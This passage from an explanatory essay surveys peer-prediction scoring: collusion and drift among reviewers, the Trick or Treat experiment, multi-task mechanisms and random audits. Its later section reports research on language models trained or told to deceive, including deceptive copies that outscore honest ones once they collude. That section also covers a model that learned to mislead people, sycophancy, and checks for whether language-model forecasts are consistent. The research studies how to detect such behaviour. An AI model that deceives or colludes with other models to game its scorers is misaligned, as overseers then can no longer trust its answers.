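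Reviewers can gain from colluding without involving the whole panel. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, worked out how large a group must be before it gains by departing from honesty. In their version of peer prediction, the company scores each reviewer against all the others and takes the average. Suppose some members of a 50-person panel agree to write "favourable" whatever they think of the plan. A colluder averages −0.72 against honest colleagues, which is worse than the average for honesty, but −0.41 against fellow colluders. Once the group has 11 members, they score higher on average by colluding than by being honest.

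Han, Tao and colleagues also consider more cautious colluders, who take part only if they expect not to lose, whichever signal they receive. A reviewer who dislikes the plan has the most to lose by writing "favourable", and she can expect to benefit from the agreement only if the group has at least 18 members. The company could compare scoring rules by these thresholds and choose the one that requires the largest group of colluders.

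Collusion is less rewarding under some scores for numerical reports. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) analyses a network of sensors whose reports determine a credit. If some sensors add the same amount to their reports, those reports move away from the rest and the sensors lose points. The penalty shrinks as the group grows but reaches zero only when every sensor joins in, and then the exaggeration can't be detected from the reports. A shared exaggeration therefore never improves the sensors' scores, but whoever controls them could still gain if the larger credit is worth more than the penalty, which is small for a large group.

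### Silent drift

Reviewers can drift into agreement without talking to each other, simply by responding sensibly to what they expect from each other. With the payments above, a reviewer should write "favourable" if she thinks the probability that her peer will do so is above 0.539. If everyone else is honest, a reviewer who dislikes the plan puts that probability at 0.411, so she writes "unfavourable". If a tenth of the panel writes "favourable" on everything out of laziness, the probability rises to 0.47 and she still writes "unfavourable". If more than 22 per cent of the panel does this, the probability passes 0.539, and she and everyone else who dislikes the plan should write "favourable" too.

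Reviewers may stop making an effort much sooner. When all of a reviewer's colleagues are honest, reading the plan is worth 0.060 points to her, or about $300. When a tenth of them write "favourable" without reading it, reading is worth only 0.032 points, or about $160. A reviewer whose time costs $300 will then stop reading, which further reduces the reward for the others. If a company pays only just enough for effort, its whole panel could stop reading.

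Drift can also start when everyone does the work. If impressions vary by degree but people can choose from only a few reports, those near a cut-off have a reason to switch their report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyzes this drift under output agreement. In its example, each grader's impression of an essay is the sum of a quality that all graders perceive and her own error. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so the average impression is 0. A teacher asks the graders to write "high" if their impression is above 0.1.

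If the cut-off is 0.1, a grader with an impression of 0.11 ought to write "high". But because part of her impression is probably error, she gives a peer only a 48 per cent chance of being above 0.1, so she writes "low". If the graders closest to the line all do this, the real cut-off becomes, say, 0.13. Graders just above 0.13 then face the same choice, and the cut-off keeps rising until everyone writes "low" about every essay. If the teacher starts with a cut-off below 0, everyone ends up writing "high". A cut-off of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but the slightest error starts the cut-off moving up or down.

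### What paid players did

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on uninformative equilibria. The experiment recruited about 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and told them a story about Halloween. A group of children visit a house, which is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child secretly receives either a gummy bear or a packet of M&M's. The probability of a gummy bear is 0.8 at a type A house and 0.3 at a type B house. A clown then asks each child which sweet she got and pays her based on her claim and the other children's claims. These probabilities are the same as in the ten-year plan example, with a gummy bear corresponding to a favourable impression of the plan.

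The players had to pass a quiz before they could start. They played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds, with the payment table in front of them. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Their bonus was their average payment, between $0.10 and $1.50. The researchers tried four payment rules, all of which had a truthful equilibrium:

| Payment rule | Games that settled on fixed answers | Games that settled on honesty |
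|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and matching on M&M's pays most | About 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| Matching pays the same for both sweets | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| No equilibrium in which all four players give the same fixed answer | Under 5% | None |
| Identical fixed answers pay 0.15 each, honesty 0.50 | Under 2% | None |

Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with about 15 to 20 per cent under the first, third and fourth rules.

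Under the second rule, players seemed to drift towards the same answer without communicating. The two fixed answers paid the same, so the payments gave players no reason to prefer either. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55 per cent, and nearly all the players who began honestly and then changed strategy switched to gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they had switched deliberately after noticing which sweet the others were more likely to have.

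The results for the third and fourth rules are more discouraging for designers. These rules stopped players from settling on fixed answers but didn't make them honest. More than half of the players under the third rule claimed each sweet about half the time, whatever they had received. They may have been exploring a payment table that they found too complicated. Removing the bad equilibria, or lowering their payoffs, was not enough to lead players to the honest one.

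The experiment was in some ways unusually favourable to collusion. The same people played together for many rounds, and the instructions emphasised that claiming either sweet was acceptable. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody told the players about the truthful equilibrium, though a real company would want to. Honesty also took no effort, and the people on the flat fee played alone without seeing anyone else's claims, so they may have been honest partly because they had nobody to imitate.

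Another 2014 experiment, by Faltings and co-workers, found no problem with uninformative equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that this was because its questions had many possible answers, which makes it harder for participants to settle on the same one. A panel that judges a single plan once can't learn to coordinate over repeated rounds, but its question has only two answers, and one is the obvious choice for anyone who hasn't read the plan.

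### Comparing agreement across many plans

If a company has only one plan, it can't easily tell whether its reviewers agree because they have read it or because they always say the same thing. With several plans it can. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, built the first multi-task mechanism on this idea. In its simplest form, it pays a reviewer as follows:

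1. The company chooses a plan that she and a colleague have both reviewed. She gains a point if their reports match.
2. It then chooses a second plan that she has reviewed and a third that her colleague has reviewed. She loses a point if her report on the second matches her colleague's report on the third.

Her expected payment is therefore the probability of agreement on the same plan minus the probability of agreement on different plans.

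Suppose the company has many plans like the ten-year plan, with the same probabilities. Two honest reviewers agree about the same plan with probability 0.68 if it will succeed and 0.58 if it will fail, an average of 0.63. On different plans they agree only by coincidence, with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Honest reviewers therefore earn an average of 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 points per plan. Reviewers who always write "favourable" gain a point and lose a point each time, so they earn 0. Reviewers who toss coins also average 0, because they agree no more often on the same plan than on different ones.

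The method also works for the optimistic panel, with a prior of 0.9, and the company doesn't need to know the prior. The mechanism uses each report once for a possible reward and once for a possible penalty. If a reviewer on that panel dislikes a plan and writes "unfavourable", she has a 0.34 chance of matching her colleague's report on it and a 0.25 chance of matching an unrelated report, so she expects to gain 0.09. If she writes "favourable", the chances are 0.66 and 0.75, so she expects to lose 0.09.

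Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, even if some reviewers are better judges than others. If every plan also has some chance, however small, of getting a trustworthy reviewer, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium. They assume that questions have yes-or-no answers and reviewers don't know who their colleagues are.

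Later mechanisms relax some of these conditions. The correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues handles questions with more than two answers. If reviewers can grade plans as poor, fair, good or excellent, "good" from one reviewer may often go with "excellent" from another. The mechanism treats two grades as matching, for both the reward and the penalty, if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A reviewer may then have no reason to distinguish "good" from "excellent", but she can't gain by lying. Shnayder and colleagues found that rewarding only identical grades wouldn't have been safe on a large online-course platform, because the grades didn't meet the necessary condition.

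Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, based a mechanism on the determinant of a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurs. For two honest reviewers in the example, the table of probabilities is:

| | Second reviewer "favourable" | Second reviewer "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer "favourable" | 0.365 | 0.185 |
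| First reviewer "unfavourable" | 0.185 | 0.265 |

The determinant is 0.365 × 0.265 − 0.185 × 0.185 = 0.0625. If a reviewer always gives the same answer, one row or column contains only zeros, so the determinant is zero. If she writes "favourable" for half of the plans she dislikes, the determinant halves. The company divides the plans into two sets, calculates a determinant for each and pays in proportion to their product, so her expected payment falls to a quarter.

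A colleague's lies also multiply the determinant by some factor, but the first reviewer can't change that factor, so honesty is her best policy with any colleague. If the colleague always gives the same answer, the factor is zero, and honesty scores zero like every other policy. For the same reason, the method gives a reviewer no incentive to work hard if nobody else does.

The three mechanisms compare as follows:

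| Mechanism | Number of plans needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Three, of which each reviewer reads two | Honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more |
| Correlated agreement | Three if the company knows which answers go together, many if it has to learn this from the reports | No way of reporting pays more than honesty, and reporting without looking pays less |
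| Determinant | Two for each possible answer, so four for yes-or-no questions, all read by both reviewers | Honesty is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do |

Kong and Schoenebeck explain such methods by the principle that distorting a signal can't add information. Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism is based on the same principle. Kong and Schoenebeck's own mechanisms, however, need a very large number of questions.

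Multi-task mechanisms also have a problem when impressions come in degrees. Frongillo and colleagues found that Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism stops reports from drifting towards a constant answer under suitable conditions, but often allows only one stable cut-off between "favourable" and "unfavourable". The distribution of impressions determines that cut-off, so the company can't choose how good a plan must be to count as "favourable". Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, and letting the company convert it into a yes or no.

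For a company with one ten-year plan, the hardest requirement to meet is having several similar, independent plans. It could ask its reviewers to judge other long-term plans as well. But if most of those are routine, how the reviewers usually judge them will be a poor guide to how often they would agree by chance about an unusual one. And if the same adviser wrote all the plans, they may all fail because of the same mistaken assumption.

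### Agreement on a cheap cue

All these mechanisms assume that reviewers share only the impression they form by reading carefully. But they can also see how long a plan is. Suppose half of the company's plans are longer than 50 pages and length is unrelated to quality. If reviewers write "favourable" about the long plans and "unfavourable" about the short ones, their reports on the same plan always match, and their reports on different plans match half the time. Without reading any plans, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per plan, four times as much as honest reviewers.

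The penalty that eliminates constant answers doesn't eliminate these, because they vary from plan to plan just as honest answers do. Raising the payment per point doesn't help either. At $2,400 per point, honest reviewers earn $300, which only covers the cost of reading, and those who go by length earn $1,200. At ten times that rate, honest reviewers make $2,700 after the cost of reading, and the others make $12,000.

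Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no method can avoid this problem if it relies only on reports and works without information about how people's signals are distributed. Such a method can't detect which signal people are reporting. If an easily observed cue has exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful judgments, the method rewards both equally, and everyone is better off using the cue because observing it takes no effort. If the cue produces more agreement than careful judgment, as length does in the example, the advantage is even greater.

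If everyone else is honest, a reviewer who judges plans by their length earns nothing. In the example, if we ignore the effort of reading, she does better than an honest reviewer only if more than a fifth of her colleagues also go by length. There are many possible cues, and reviewers who can't talk to each other may not settle on the same one. But they may also settle on length without trying to game the scoring, because they sincerely believe that a long plan is a thorough one.

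Irrelevant features influence people who grade each other's work. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* found that students rated work from their own country 3.6 per cent higher than other work. Kong mentions that one way around the problem is to assume that more sophisticated reviewers know what less sophisticated ones believe, as experts on US geography know that most people will say Florida. The company could then ask for those beliefs too. But the assumption fails if the reviewers who read the plan carefully can't guess which cue the others used.

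### Checking a random share

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose to check a random share of the reports against a trusted evaluator's and pay a flat fee for the rest. The evaluator can make mistakes, as long as reviewers can predict her verdict better by reading carefully than by relying on any easily observed cue. Unlike peer prediction, this can give a reviewer a reason to be honest whatever her colleagues do.

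Suppose the company checks a reviewer's report on each plan with probability p, using Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula at $12,000 per point, with the trusted evaluator in place of the colleague. If the evaluator is only as perceptive as an ordinary reviewer, a reviewer who reads the plans and reports honestly earns an average of 0.125 points, or $1,500, on each plan checked. A reviewer who goes by length earns nothing on average. Reading a plan costs $300, so it pays to read if p × $1,500 is more than $300, which requires the company to check more than a fifth of the plans. If the evaluator is an expert who reaches the right verdict 95 per cent of the time, the honest reviewer earns $2,700 on each plan checked, and the company needs to check only about 11 per cent.

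Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that using peer prediction for the unchecked plans is worse than paying a flat fee for them. Suppose the company uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, at the same rate, for every plan it doesn't check. Reviewers who all go by length now earn $6,000 on each of those plans. Honest reviewers earn $1,500 on every plan, or $1,200 after the cost of reading. For honesty to pay better, 6,000 × (1 − p) must be less than 1,200, so the company has to check more than 80 per cent of the plans, instead of 20 per cent with the flat fee. It would have to check 84 per cent to persuade a single reviewer to start reading when all the others go by length.

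Under the general theorem, the flat fee never requires more checking than the combination if the aim is to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the theorem's conditions hold, under natural assumptions, for every method they knew of that doesn't need the prior. They treat the rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for a company's money.

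Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort" at the scale needed. The two views can be reconciled, because the share of plans the company must check depends on the size of the reward. If it could pay only $2,400 per point, honesty would earn a reviewer $300 on a checked plan, and the company would have to check every plan. At $120,000 per point, it would need to check one in fifty. Random checks are efficient if the company can offer a large reward for the few reports it checks and if reviewers don't mind the risk.

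Peer prediction can work alongside trusted reports if people know their place in a hierarchy. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a design by de Alfaro and co-workers for grading in large classes. Teaching staff check the students at the top of a tree, and peer prediction sets the rewards for each layer below. If the top students are honest, the next layer should be honest too, and so on down the tree. This makes honesty the only equilibrium. The design is similar to putting trusted reviewers at the end of a self-resolving market.

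The company could also decide what to check after seeing the reports. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies people who report their own competence and may be audited, with a probability that depends on what they report. When an audit reveals the truth exactly, the paper's main class of mechanisms achieves the best trade-off between the amount of auditing and the bias in the reports. The paper offers other mechanisms for less reliable audits.

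For the ten-year plan itself, the trusted report would have to be another judgment, perhaps from an expert who spends months on the plan. Random checks against her report would then show whether the reviewers had read the plan as carefully as she did, but would also reward them for sharing her mistakes.

### Trials in peer grading and forecasting

Peer grading is well suited to testing these ideas because a class has many similar assignments and staff can grade a few of them. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that their system, which used random checks and no peer prediction, worked well over three years in a large class. This is evidence that the system is practical, but it doesn't show how the same students would have graded under peer prediction.

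Other courses have used staff grades to measure students' accuracy rather than reward it. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (2013) describes two online courses, each with about 3,600 students. Staff graded three to five submissions for each assignment and hid them among those the students had to mark. Students assessed each of these submissions 160 times on average. They didn't know which submissions staff had graded, so comparing their grades with the staff's shows how accurately they marked without the threat of a check.

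Students can grade fairly well without special payments. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* describes a large online class in which 43 per cent of students received a peer grade within 5 per cent of the staff grade, and 66 per cent received one within 10 per cent. Clearer grading instructions reduced the median error from 12.4 to 9.9 per cent. Any payment scheme would have to improve on such simple measures.

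*Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from edX. Correlated agreement produced the least variable rewards, but the gain from effort was fairly low under every mechanism because students often disagreed even when grading the same work. The ten-year plan has the same problem. An honest reviewer gains only 0.125 points per plan on average, while her score on any one plan may be anything from −1 to 1. She would have to review about 120 plans before her expected average was two standard errors above zero.

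This matters if the company wants to use the scores to identify its best reviewers. A method can make honesty the best strategy on average and still reward many careful reviewers less than careless ones. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that a mechanism should be judged on whether its rewards turn out to be fair, as well as on whether it discourages lying. They tested mechanisms for both properties on simulated and real peer-assessment data.

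The closest attempt to apply a multi-task mechanism to long-range questions is a 2020 study by Mandal and co-workers, which Lehmann describes. They recruited forecasters on Mechanical Turk and tested several schemes, including a hybrid of proper scoring and correlated agreement. Because the hybrid increased participants' engagement, they inferred that it would give the best accuracy for more distant events. Lehmann calls this inference "dubious" and notes that nothing else in the method concerned long-term forecasting.

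In every group, the average forecast error was larger than random guessing would produce, so the study can't show which payment rule draws out more knowledge. The researchers also compared participants' reports with averaged forecasts from an earlier tournament that rewarded forecasters under a proper scoring rule. The participants were therefore trying to match people who already had a reason to be honest. They couldn't collude with those people or converge with them on uninformed answers, so the study didn't test either risk.

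## Experiments in which language models are scored against each other

Language models make deception and collusion easier to study, because researchers can tell a model to lie and choose how many others lie with it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) did this in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, using 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. They hid the right answers from the scoring method and used them only to check how well it worked.

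### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

The method is based on Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, in which an expert predicts a target's report with and without seeing a source's report. Here the sources and targets are language models that answer the same question, and the expert, or scorer, is another language model, often a much smaller one.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can therefore also calculate the probability it gives to an answer that another model wrote. Qiu and colleagues use this as follows:

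1. They show the scorer three earlier questions with the target's answers, then the new question, and calculate the probability it gives to the target's actual answer.
2. They repeat this with the source's answers included.
3. The source's score is the gain in log-probability: log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Each model takes both roles with every other, and the method adds up its scores as a source.

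Suppose a scorer has the probabilities from the ten-year plan example but hasn't read the plan. It puts the probability that the target's review is favourable at 0.55, and raises this to 0.664 after seeing a favourable review from the source. A source who gives a favourable review therefore gains ln(0.664 / 0.55) = 0.19 if the target's review is also favourable and loses 0.29 if it isn't. A source who liked the plan expects to gain 0.027 by saying so and to lose 0.103 by lying.

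Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and scorers from the same population. But these results apply to models that try to maximise their scores, either because they were trained to or because they reason about how to. Most of the models in the experiments did neither, so the theorems alone can't show that the scores will separate honest answers from deceptive ones.

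### Retraining a deceptive model

In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and deliberately lowered its accuracy by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they told to deceive. SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of the size, scored these answers. The researchers made 120,000 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

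This training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than the usual alternative, in which a language model judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge was about 50 times larger than the scorer. But three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if most were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could reveal which models had been told to deceive. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the scorers and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, probably because its false answers convinced them. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer.

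If honest answers resemble each other, the method may just be favouring the more common kind of answer. Qiu and colleagues therefore tried participants from different model families, and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The results were similar, as they were for MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

The method needs more computation than a language model acting as a judge. Using a 7-billion-parameter scorer to score two 8-billion-parameter models on all the questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor. A judge the same size as the scorer takes 10 to 30 hours to rate one 8-billion-parameter model.

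### Why a weaker scorer can do better

Peer prediction tended to detect deception better when the scorer was weaker relative to the participants. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror who predicts a defendant's answer with help from an informant. A highly capable juror can work out the answer alone and learns little from the informant, while a weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so honest information makes the prediction much better and false information makes it much worse.

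The formula implies the same thing. A source can raise the log-probability of the target's answer by at most 0.11 if the scorer already gives that answer a probability of 0.9, but by up to 2.3 if the scorer starts at 0.1.

The pattern isn't smooth, however. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, and Qiu and colleagues scored them with models from the same family that were the same size or smaller. The honest copy scored higher on 80 per cent of questions with a scorer of 0.5 billion parameters, 77 per cent with 1.5 billion, only 44 per cent with 3 billion and 74 per cent with 7 billion. A company therefore can't assume that a weak scorer will work. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several scorers on a small set of questions with known answers, but such questions are easier to find for arithmetic than for ten-year plans.

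### Where the scores fail

An honest model can be wrong, so a method that detects deception may still be poor at identifying correct answers. The table shows the correlation between the scores of individual answers and whether those answers were correct:

| Parameters of the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
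| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest scorer, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. That scorer was bigger than three of the four participants and almost as big as the fourth. A judge the same size as that scorer did better than peer prediction with any scorer, so peer prediction had an advantage in this test only where no capable judge was available.

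Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to correctness having only two values. This can explain only part of the problem. If the scores followed a normal distribution and half the answers were right, scores that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness. It also can't explain why some correlations were negative.

The scores were more informative when Qiu and colleagues averaged them over a whole subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was then 0.50 overall, but it varied enormously between fields:

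| Field | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In the humanities, the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy, and in general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. The method also did better on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions.

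A scorer that never sees the right answer can also reward a shared falsehood. Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, and used Mistral 7B to score all four. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but once half the copies were deceptive, they scored higher.

A much smaller scorer, SmolLM-360M, worked better. The honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a copy that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same generally lowered its own score. This is encouraging for training, where a model responds to changes in its own score. But a company that picked the model with the highest score could still get a deceptive one. The theorems don't cover collusion, and Qiu and colleagues regard it as an unsolved problem.

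### Peer Elicitation Games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model generates answers and three others, called discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. Kong's determinant mechanism rewards each discriminator by comparing its verdicts with the others', without using a scorer model.

The reward in that mechanism is proportional to the product of two determinants. If a discriminator reversed all its verdicts, both determinants would change sign and their product would stay the same, so it would receive the same reward as an honest one. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the models start close to honesty and stay there.

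After each of ten rounds, the discriminators' probabilities shift towards verdicts that score higher, but the underlying models do not change. The discriminators then vote, and the generator shifts towards answers that the majority accepts.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four sets of exam-style questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Best competing method | Best discriminator alone, before the game | Majority vote after the game |
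|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The competing methods also used majority votes, and the game beat them by almost 11 points on MMLU. But much of the improvement came from weaker models catching up with the strongest. On ARC-Challenge, two discriminators rose from below 60 per cent to about 86, while the one that started strongest rose only from 83 to 85. On GPQA, where questions have four options, every method scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

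The proof assumes that the discriminators' verdicts are conditionally independent. Chen and colleagues argue that they are, because the models run separately, but separately run models can still share errors they learned in training. One discriminator was the same model as the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, and another came from the same Qwen family. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the method to work only for factual questions.

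### Training a model on its own answers

The peers can also be several answers from one model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies the Bayesian truth serum to such answers to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A user states a view on a true-or-false question, and the model produces a group of answers, each with a prediction of how the whole group will answer. Each answer's truth serum score is its reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

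After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Rewarding the model for correct answers produced about the same improvement.

One doubt about the serum's experiments on people is that the promise of a reward for honesty could explain their results. Such a promise can't explain the improvement here, which came from training on the scores. The improvement disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions.

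But it isn't clear that the serum's theorem explains the result either. Witkowski and Parkes's version for small groups didn't reduce sycophancy, although honesty is an equilibrium there too. The Peer Truth Serum did reduce it, although it requires no predictions. Both methods that worked reward rarer answers more, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this is why they worked. They point out that they compared only four methods on one set of questions.

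The truth serum's assumption of a common prior is usually a problem, but it is much more plausible when all the answers come from the same model and prompt. But the method only draws out what the model already believes, whether or not it is true. If the model wrongly thinks that a ten-year plan will succeed, training it to resist pressure will only make it repeat the mistake more firmly.

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three different models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference report, and each earlier answer is scored by how much it raises the log-probability of the last one. This score is similar to Qiu and colleagues', except that the model that wrote the answer also calculates the probabilities.

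Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, though Feng and colleagues found similar gains with models of up to 8 billion. They attribute the gains to larger updates for answers that predict the reference poorly, which move those answers closer to the group. But the updates they describe train each model on its own answer, which should make a poor answer more likely, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

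### When people use a language model as a shortcut

Language models also create a problem for methods that score people. Workers who copy their answers from the same model will agree without reading anything, like the reviewers who judge plans by their length. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a remedy for cases where the company knows what the shortcut is. The company gets its own answers from a language model and applies the correlated agreement mechanism only among questions to which the model gave the same answer.

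The same idea works for length. If the company compares long plans only with other long plans, and short plans only with other short ones, reviewers who go by length agree about different plans as often as about the same plan. They therefore earn 1 − 1 = 0 points per plan instead of 0.5. Honest reviewers still earn 0.125, because length is unrelated to quality in that example.

The proof that no form of cheating benefits a worker assumes that the answer the company gets from a language model accounts for nearly all of the agreement that cheating produces. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five language models and found it generally false. Even two answers from the same model shared something that a third answer from it didn't capture. A weaker condition usually held if the company used the same model as the cheaters: after allowing for the model's answer, people agreed with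 each other more than the cheaters agreed with anyone. This is enough to discourage workers who copy some or all of their answers, but not those who read the question, form an opinion and blend it with the model's.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real workers' judgments of offensive comments and of competing chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a real worker scored higher than a cheater:

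| Task | Ordinary correlated agreement | Adjusted for the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made a large difference only for the chatbot answers. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds for that task, the ordinary method scored 0.43 or less, so it was more likely to flag real workers than cheaters. The corresponding figure for the adjusted method was 0.77, and it stayed above 0.43 in most of the bad cases.

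The method can reward only what people know and the language model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small models. They expect the gap between models and people to shrink. As it does, such a method will have less to reward.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply a similar principle to a whole set of judgments by one model. They start with many claims and search for a set of "true" and "false" labels that the model finds easy to predict from each other. The score for a set of labels is

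α × the sum over all claims of log P(this claim's label | the claim and all the other labels) − the number of contradictions,

where α is a positive number that sets how much predictability counts.

If every claim is labelled "true", each label is easy to predict, just as reviewers who always write "favourable" are easy to match. The penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum "true", prevents this. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty in a test on helpfulness, the search almost always ended with every claim given the same label.

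Training on these labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. In recognising correct solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy was 77 per cent with these labels and 78 per cent with correct ones. In recognising true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 91 and 92 per cent. In judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68 per cent with these labels and 66 per cent with ordinary human labels.

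Wen and colleagues also tried a larger version of the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading model of 2025. They used the model's own labels to train a reward model, which scores answers during training, and then used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant did about as well as one based on high-quality human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. However, another reward model judged the assistants, so the results reflect its standards as well as the assistants' quality.

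The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because nothing in the labels indicated that preference.

A more serious risk is that the model finds the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of related methods on politicians' statements and other difficult material. They didn't test Wen and colleagues' method, but they included one that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even though the prompt was about whether a statement was true. Labels based on politics can predict each other very well, so this is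 another case of agreement on an easy cue.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which nearly all the examples were correct, and sets that mixed mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false. No method was reliable under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. These conditions are likely to arise with strategic plans, because a company may unknowingly have collected mostly bad plans, and the model may know too little about some of them to give a useful answer.

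### Checking whether forecasts are consistent

Another approach is to check whether one forecaster's probabilities fit together. If an AI adviser gives the ten-year plan a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.6 chance of failure, someone could bet against it and make a profit whatever happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the size of that guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the profit is

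−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This is zero if p and q add up to 1, and about 0.01 for the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues calculated similar measures for ten rules of probability. They then compared the results with the Brier scores of several language models on questions that had resolved in the summer of 2024. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent models were less accurate:

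| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

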